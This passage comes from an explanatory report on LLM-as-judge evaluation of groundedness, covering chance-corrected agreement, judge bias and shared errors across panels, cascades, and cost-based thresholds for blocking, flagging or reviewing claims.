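By the last column of the table, the old prompt looks better. But 252 of the 320 answers were grounded, so a judge that accepted every answer would match the human label 78.8 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

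κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if the judge and the human gave their labels independently, each at their usual rate. With the old prompt, GPT-5 accepted 283 of the 320 answers, or 88.4 per cent, and the human labels accepted 78.8 per cent. By chance, both would accept 0.884 × 0.788 ≈ 69.6 per cent of the answers and both would reject 0.116 × 0.212 ≈ 2.5 per cent. The expected agreement is therefore 72.1 per cent, and

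κ = (0.791 − 0.721) / (1 − 0.721) ≈ 0.25.

With the modified prompt, GPT-5 accepted only 205 answers. The agreement expected by chance fell to 58.1 per cent and kappa rose to 0.32, although raw agreement was lower. A judge that accepts every answer has a kappa of 0. GPT-4o came close to accepting every answer with the most lenient of Jacovi and colleagues' templates. It judged 84 per cent of the answers correctly, but its kappa was about 0.

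### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared raw and chance-corrected agreement for 21 judges in March and April 2026. A judge has to identify which of two answers people preferred in MT-Bench, which is objectively correct in JudgeBench, and which the benchmark's makers chose as better in RewardBench. The table gives kappa and rank for five of the judges.

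| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.898 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2nd) | 0.875 (1st) | 0.879 (4th) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3rd) | 0.545 (13th) | 0.826 (12th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) | 0.769 (17th) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) | 0.834 (10th) |

Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places in rank between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, and Llama moved 15. One reason is that the judges' kappas span only 0.135 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.604 on JudgeBench, so a small difference on MT-Bench can move a judge several places. The benchmarks also measure different abilities, predicting people's preferences on MT-Bench and recognising correct answers on JudgeBench.

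Raw agreement was higher than kappa by an average of about 39 points on MT-Bench, 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute the gaps to chance agreement, which can't fully explain the one on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement there was 0.849 and its kappa was 0.511. If the three labels (either answer or a tie) were equally likely, correcting for chance would lower 0.849 only to 0.77. Most of the gap is probably there because the raw figure leaves out the cases that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them.

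A judge that gives consistent verdicts can still be biased. Qwen3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, with a reliability of 0.992, but on MT-Bench it changed its verdict in 19 per cent of cases when the order of the two answers was swapped. Rerunning a judge reveals random variation but not a bias that recurs every time. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark that also scores faithfulness, found that replacing the judge changed scores more than rerunning the same one, and recommends reading its rankings as broad tiers.

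None of Norman and colleagues' benchmarks tests groundedness, so developers can't use their rankings to choose a judge for it. What a judge measures can matter more than its general ability. In *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, Tran, McCarthy and colleagues entered several judges in a contest to reproduce a human ranking of report-writing systems. A small NLI model that checked whether cited documents supported their sentences reached a Kendall's tau of 0.56. A judge built on GPT-4o mini that checked reports against a list of required content reached 0.30, not far above the 0.22 for ranking reports by length. The human ranking put much weight on citations, which favoured the NLI model.

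### When is a difference between two systems real?

Godbole and Jia show how far a judge's estimate of a system's error rate can be from the human estimate. In one system's summaries of interviews, people found 19.2 per cent of the claims unsupported. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 6.3 per cent unsupported and the MiniCheck model based on RoBERTa labelled 31.4 per cent, although the two models had nearly equal balanced accuracy on these summaries (68.5 and 68.8 per cent).

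Comparisons between systems were more reliable. For each pair of systems, Godbole and Jia tested whether the difference in error rates was statistically significant, using the human labels and then the checker's verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the labels on 26 per cent of pairs and the larger MiniCheck model on 20 per cent, either finding a significant difference where the labels showed none or missing one. No checker found a significant difference in the opposite direction from the labels, but this was a weak test because the labels showed no significant difference for most pairs.

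A judge can also score two equally good systems differently. In this invented example, system A copies from its source, system B paraphrases, and the judge has the bias towards copied wording described above.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are really unsupported | 10% | 10% |
| Judge's catch rate | 50% | 70% |
| Judge's keep rate | 95% | 88% |
| Claims that the judge flags | 9.5% | 17.8% |

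System B appears almost twice as bad. Testing more claims would only make this false result more statistically significant, because a confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for the judge's bias.

Hand checks can expose the problem if they cover claims from both systems, as Godbole and Jia recommend, and include claims that the judge accepted. If *F* is the share of claims flagged, *r* the share of flagged claims that are really unsupported, and *m* the share of accepted claims that are really unsupported, the true rate is

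F × r + (1 − F) × m.

For system A, a large enough hand check would find that *r* is 53 per cent and *m* is 5.5 per cent. For system B, it would find that *r* is 39 per cent and *m* is 3.6 per cent. The true rate for both systems is then 10 per cent. Reading only the flagged claims would reveal the false alarms but not the errors that the judge missed.

This method becomes more precise with more hand labels. With 100 flagged and 200 accepted claims labelled from each system, the 95 per cent interval around the difference would extend about 4 points either way. Those 600 labels would show that the apparent gap of 8 points was false, but would not confirm a real gap of 2 points. Mistakes in the hand labels would add uncertainty.

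Researchers can also use hand labels to adjust the judge's cut-off. Godbole and Jia chose a cut-off that made the judge's error rate match the human one for a single system, then applied it to five others. On descriptions of businesses, the average error in the estimated rate fell from 15.4 to 6.0 points. Choosing the cut-off with the highest balanced accuracy instead raised the average error to 19.3 points. Even the 6.0-point error is larger than many differences between competing systems.

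A second judge costs much less than 600 hand labels. If one system's lead disappears when the judge changes, as Claude Haiku's lead over Llama did in Mohammadi's study, a developer can't attribute the lead to the systems. If the lead survives a judge from another family and a reworded prompt, family preference and the original wording are unlikely explanations, but a weakness the judges share could still explain it. All five of Godbole and Jia's checkers penalised paraphrase, so a second checker could easily show the same false difference between systems A and B.

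## Do several judges do better than one, and when should an answer be blocked?

If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6 per cent of the time. Real judges share weaknesses, such as the bias against paraphrase that Godbole and Jia found in all five of their checkers, so voting helps much less.

### Shared errors

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families labelled NLI examples that 100 people had also labelled. A standard formula converts a panel into an equivalent number of independent votes:

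n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On 1,000 examples from the dataset MNLI, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of these examples. It would have been right on about 94 per cent if the judges' errors had been independent. The best single judge scored 71.8 per cent, and on the SNLI dataset the best judge scored 84.2 per cent while the panel scored 77.7. But Kohli picked the best judge using the same labels used to score it, and it was a different model on each dataset. A developer who doesn't know which judge is best could still gain from a panel, since the average judge scored only 67.5 per cent on MNLI.

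Even a unanimous verdict can be wrong. All nine judges in Kohli's panel agreed on 319 of the MNLI examples and were wrong on 29 of them. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their mistakes were false contradictions. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) warns that a panel can look confident only because its members have the same bias.

A much larger panel doesn't solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes. They also found that choosing judges for their differences helped a little. Replacing one or two members of a panel of the five or seven most accurate judges with judges ranked 15th or lower raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

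### Weighing the answers

GauntletScore combines its two decision models, Readers A and B, with a slower general model, Reader C, using fixed rules instead of a simple vote. The system breaks a claim into parts and asks the readers closed questions about each part. It starts from even odds that the claim is supported and multiplies them by a number for each answer. For example, if two answers multiply the odds by 4 and by 3, the odds become 12 to 1, a probability of 92 per cent. The actual multipliers are secret, but a cap limits how far any one answer can move the result.

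Reader C also checks a claim unless readers A and B both find it supported with high confidence. A weighted vote settles disagreements, and a contradiction counts only when two readers agree on it. Evidence with the same origin counts once, and a claim holds only if all its parts hold. The system stores every answer, so a reviewer can see which part of a claim failed.

Hobbs and Hinson, who sell GauntletScore, compared it with Readers A and B on the 29,320 test claims of LLM-AggreFact.

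| System | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.51% |
| Reader A alone | 89.1% | 66.6% | 77.85% |
| Reader B alone | 88.4% | 66.3% | 77.34% |

The leads of 1.66 and 2.17 points are statistically significant, but they shrink to 0.90 and 1.32 without AggreFact-CNN, the dataset with only 57 unsupported claims. GauntletScore is also stricter than Readers A and B. Hobbs and Hinson scored those readers only at a cut-off of 0.5, and at a higher cut-off they would have caught more unsupported claims too. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of GauntletScore's higher catch rate comes from combining judges.

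Reader C alone did about as well as the full GauntletScore system, which scored 0.37 points higher on a sample of 2,992 claims (95 per cent interval −0.66 to +1.37). The system saved little on Reader C's fees, because Readers A and B settled only 20 per cent of the claims without Reader C. Their joint verdict was right on 98.7 per cent of those claims.

Another way to combine judges is to learn from labelled examples how much weight to give each one. RAIM, by Onofri and Di Pietro (2026), does this with ten small open models and a logistic regression. According to Hobbs and Hinson, its balanced accuracy on eight faithfulness benchmarks was about 2.9 points below a frontier judge's, and it cost about 1/64 as much.

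Learned weights can help when one judge is badly biased. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a study of accounting checks, a biased model lowered the F1 of an equal vote to 0.671, below the best single model's 0.713. A trained combination that also took the content into account reached 0.817. Weighting the votes alone may not be enough, because the established methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

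### Escalating difficult claims

A *cascade* uses a cheap judge first and passes some claims to a better one. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested this on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. The decision model Jev judged every claim, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rejudged those where Jev's confidence was below a threshold. As a control, the researchers also sent randomly chosen claims to Astra. Both researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells claim verification.

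| Method | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Least confident 30% escalated | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| Random 31% escalated | 73.4% | about 20.4% (expected) | $2.81 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |

The cascade cost about a third as much as GPT-6 Astra, and the difference in balanced accuracy could be due to chance. The difference between random escalation and GPT-6 Astra could also be due to chance. This is expected when two judges have nearly equal scores, because any random mixture of them will score about the same. The saving came from sending fewer claims to the expensive model, which didn't require the confidence signal.

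A team that cared only about balanced accuracy could use Jev alone for five cents. The reason to pay for GPT-6 Astra is that it accepts fewer unsupported claims, but the cascade loses more than half of that advantage.

Choosing which claims to escalate by Jev's confidence beat choosing them at random at all six budgets tested, by 0.65 to 2.51 points, but only one of the six differences was clearly larger than chance. A correct verdict from Jev had higher confidence than a wrong one 72 per cent of the time, which leaves many confident errors that a cascade never escalates. Both models were wrong on 66 claims, about three times as many as if their errors had been independent.

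Confidence was a better guide on other tasks. A different paper with a similar title, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), found that when Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, its judgments were wrong only 2.1 per cent of the time on RewardBench and 6.5 per cent on JudgeBench, neither of which tests whether a source supports a claim.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, found that adding a second judge improved source checking on 2,675 RAGTruth answers. Their most accurate decision model, from Perplexity, had a balanced accuracy of 82.7 per cent, the same as the general model GPT-6 Sol. Passing the Perplexity model's least confident verdicts to Jev raised this to 84.6 per cent, at no more than 3.3 per cent of GPT-6 Sol's cost. A majority vote of three decision models did worse than the Perplexity model alone.

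The gain probably came from the two models having different weaknesses. Perplexity's model missed 31.5 per cent of the unfaithful answers and Jev missed 20.6 per cent, but Jev raised more false alarms. Liu and colleagues chose the models and their order using the test data, so the gain could be smaller on new answers. Choosing the share of verdicts to pass on without looking at the test answers lowered the result by at most half a point.

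### More roles or a larger model

A developer can also use more computation to check a claim, by choosing a larger model, asking the same model several times, or giving several copies of a model different roles. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 300 claims. For each claim, every method received the same evidence, mixed with passages about other claims, and could not search for more. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, not enough information and conflicting evidence.

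In the version with roles, called the Tribunal, an advocate and a challenger propose quotations for or against the claim. A program checks that the quotations appear in the source. An auditor then decides what each one shows, without knowing which side it was meant to help. The program derives a verdict from the quotations that pass, or abstains if none pass.

| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
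|---|---|---|
| One judge, 9 billion parameters | 186 | 3,754 |
| One judge, 27 billion parameters | 156 | 3,824 |
| Vote of five readings by the 9-billion model | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal of 9-billion models | 164 | 17,244 |
| 9-billion judge, overruled by the Tribunal when it reaches a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 |

Assigning roles did no better than repeating the judgment, and both scored only about three points higher than the single judge while using five times the tokens. The Tribunal alone did worse because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the single judge had right. When it overruled the single judge, it changed seven correct verdicts to wrong ones but corrected a larger number.

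The larger model did worse because it more often answered that there wasn't enough information. One claim named two men who had thrown bacon at a mosque and received eight months in jail. The evidence described the crime and the sentences but didn't name the men. The smaller model called the claim supported, matching the human label, while the larger one answered that there wasn't enough information. That answer is defensible, because the prompt required evidence for the whole claim. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed the prompt with the smaller model and switched off reasoning, so the result doesn't show that larger models are worse judges in general.

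The Tribunal's behavior depended largely on the auditor's model and little on the models that proposed quotations. Using an auditor from another model family didn't make the errors more independent. The larger Qwen judge and a Gemma judge of similar size shared more errors than the two Qwen judges did. A judge from another family may therefore add less than one that is stricter or more lenient. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) likewise found that a group of models did about as well as its strongest member alone.

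Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the relevant evidence and left only the passages about other claims. The Tribunal still reached a verdict on 38 claims, compared with 43 for the single judge. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, it returned "refuted" and accurately quoted an unrelated passage about a prank website called React 365.

### When most alarms are false

Reader A raised more false alarms than true ones on RAGTruth, where only 7.8 per cent of the claims (1,269 of 16,371) are labelled unsupported. GauntletScore is stricter. The rates published by Hobbs and Hinson imply these results for the two:

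| | GauntletScore | Reader A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 90.8% | 78.9% |
| Keep rate | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Unsupported claims rejected (true alarms) | 1,152 | 1,001 |
| Supported claims rejected (false alarms) | 2,280 | 1,102 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 34% | 48% |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 117 | 268 |

GauntletScore has the higher balanced accuracy here, but only a third of its alarms are right, compared with nearly half of Reader A's. If *p* is the share of claims that are unsupported, *c* the catch rate and *k* the keep rate, the share of alarms that are right is

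p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − k)).

At GauntletScore's rates, 86 per cent of the claims flagged as unsupported would actually be unsupported if half of all claims were, but only 6 per cent would be if one in a hundred were.

The true shares on RAGTruth are probably higher, because its annotators missed many errors. If the true number of unsupported claims were 1.68 times the labelled number, as in Yu and colleagues' relabelling, and GauntletScore caught the missed errors at the same rate as the labelled ones, about 56 per cent of its alarms would be right.

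### Setting the threshold

GauntletScore is stricter than Reader A. It catches 151 more unsupported claims but raises 1,178 more false alarms, or about eight for each extra claim caught. Leaving aside the price of the checks, it is worth using only if missing an unsupported claim does more than about eight times as much harm as a false alarm. That is probably true for a wrong dose in a medical answer, but may not be for a shop's opening hours.

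The same comparison gives a threshold for a single claim. Let *M* be the cost of accepting an unsupported claim, *F* the cost of rejecting a supported one, and *q* the probability that the claim is unsupported. Rejecting it is better when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × F, which means

q > F / (F + M).

If blocking a supported answer is as harmful as letting an unsupported one through, an answer should be blocked when the probability that it is unsupported exceeds 50 per cent. If letting an unsupported answer through is nine times as harmful, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. If the judge labels contradicted and unaddressed claims separately, the threshold can be lower for contradictions, which are usually more harmful because an unaddressed claim may still be true.

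This rule needs a judge whose probabilities are accurate. In the study by Do Rosario and Atef, people had marked 29 per cent of the claims as supported in a group to which Jev gave only about a 5 per cent chance of support. With a judge like this, a developer should try several cut-offs on labelled claims from the product and choose the one with the lowest average cost per claim:

p × (1 − c) × M + (1 − p) × (1 − k) × F.

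Balanced accuracy ranks judges as this formula does only when M/F equals (1 − p)/p, which is about 12 for the RAGTruth claims. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, Perplexity's model and GPT-6 Sol had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-6 Sol missed only 5.9 per cent of unfaithful answers and wrongly flagged 28.8 per cent of faithful ones. Perplexity's model missed 31.5 per cent and wrongly flagged 3.2 per cent. If a miss is five times as harmful as a false alarm, GPT-6 Sol's errors do half as much harm as those of Perplexity's model on that test set, where 35 per cent of the answers are unfaithful. In a product where only 5 per cent are unfaithful, they would do more than twice as much.

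### Blocking, correcting, flagging or asking a person

How much a false alarm matters also depends on the response to it. Blocking the whole answer loses the most, because one false alarm withholds every correct sentence. If errors are independent, GauntletScore passes an answer with five supported claims only 44 per cent of the time at its RAGTruth keep rate, and Reader A passes it 68 per cent of the time. Blocking makes sense when a wrong detail could do serious harm and the user can get the information elsewhere.

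Replacing only the rejected sentence preserves the rest of the answer. For example, if the judge rejects a sentence about when refunds arrive, a program could replace it with "The policy does not say when refunds arrive". But if the judge wrongly rejected a correct sentence, that replacement is a false statement about the policy. "I couldn't confirm when refunds arrive" is safer because it remains true even if the judge overlooked a passage.

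A model can also rewrite the sentence. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research showing that models tend to worsen their answers when they revise them without outside feedback. The model should therefore see the relevant passage, and the judge should check the new version.

Flagging leaves the answer in place and warns the reader. This suits an expert with the source at hand better than a customer who can't check the answer. Hobbs and Hinson point out that false flags waste experts' time and lead people to ignore the checker. Sentences without a flag can also seem verified, although some will be unsupported.

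Sending the claim to a person is worthwhile when the judge is unsure and an error would cost more than a review. If a review costs *R* and the reviewer is always right, it is the cheapest option when

R/M < q < 1 − R/F.

Suppose a miss counts as a loss of 100, a false alarm as 10 and a review as 2. The program should then accept claims with less than a 2 per cent chance of being unsupported, reject those above 80 per cent, and send the rest to a person. If a false alarm counts as a loss of only 1, the program should never send a claim for review.

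GauntletScore flags 3,432 of the RAGTruth claims. Reviewing them all at two minutes each would take about 114 hours, or about six minutes for each error found. Reader A flags about 2,100, which would take about 70 hours, or about four minutes for each error found.

Disagreement between judges can also help choose claims for review. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) found that three competent judges agreed on 89.7 per cent of cases, and recommends sending the rest to people. On the cases where the judges agreed, their kappa with the correct labels was 0.788, compared with 0.731 for a majority vote on all cases. The task was checking database queries, not claims against a source. Adding a weak judge was counterproductive, because in 142 of the 154 cases where it disagreed with a stronger judge, the stronger judge was right. Reviewers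 who see only disagreements will never see the errors that all the judges share, so they should also check some claims that every judge accepted.
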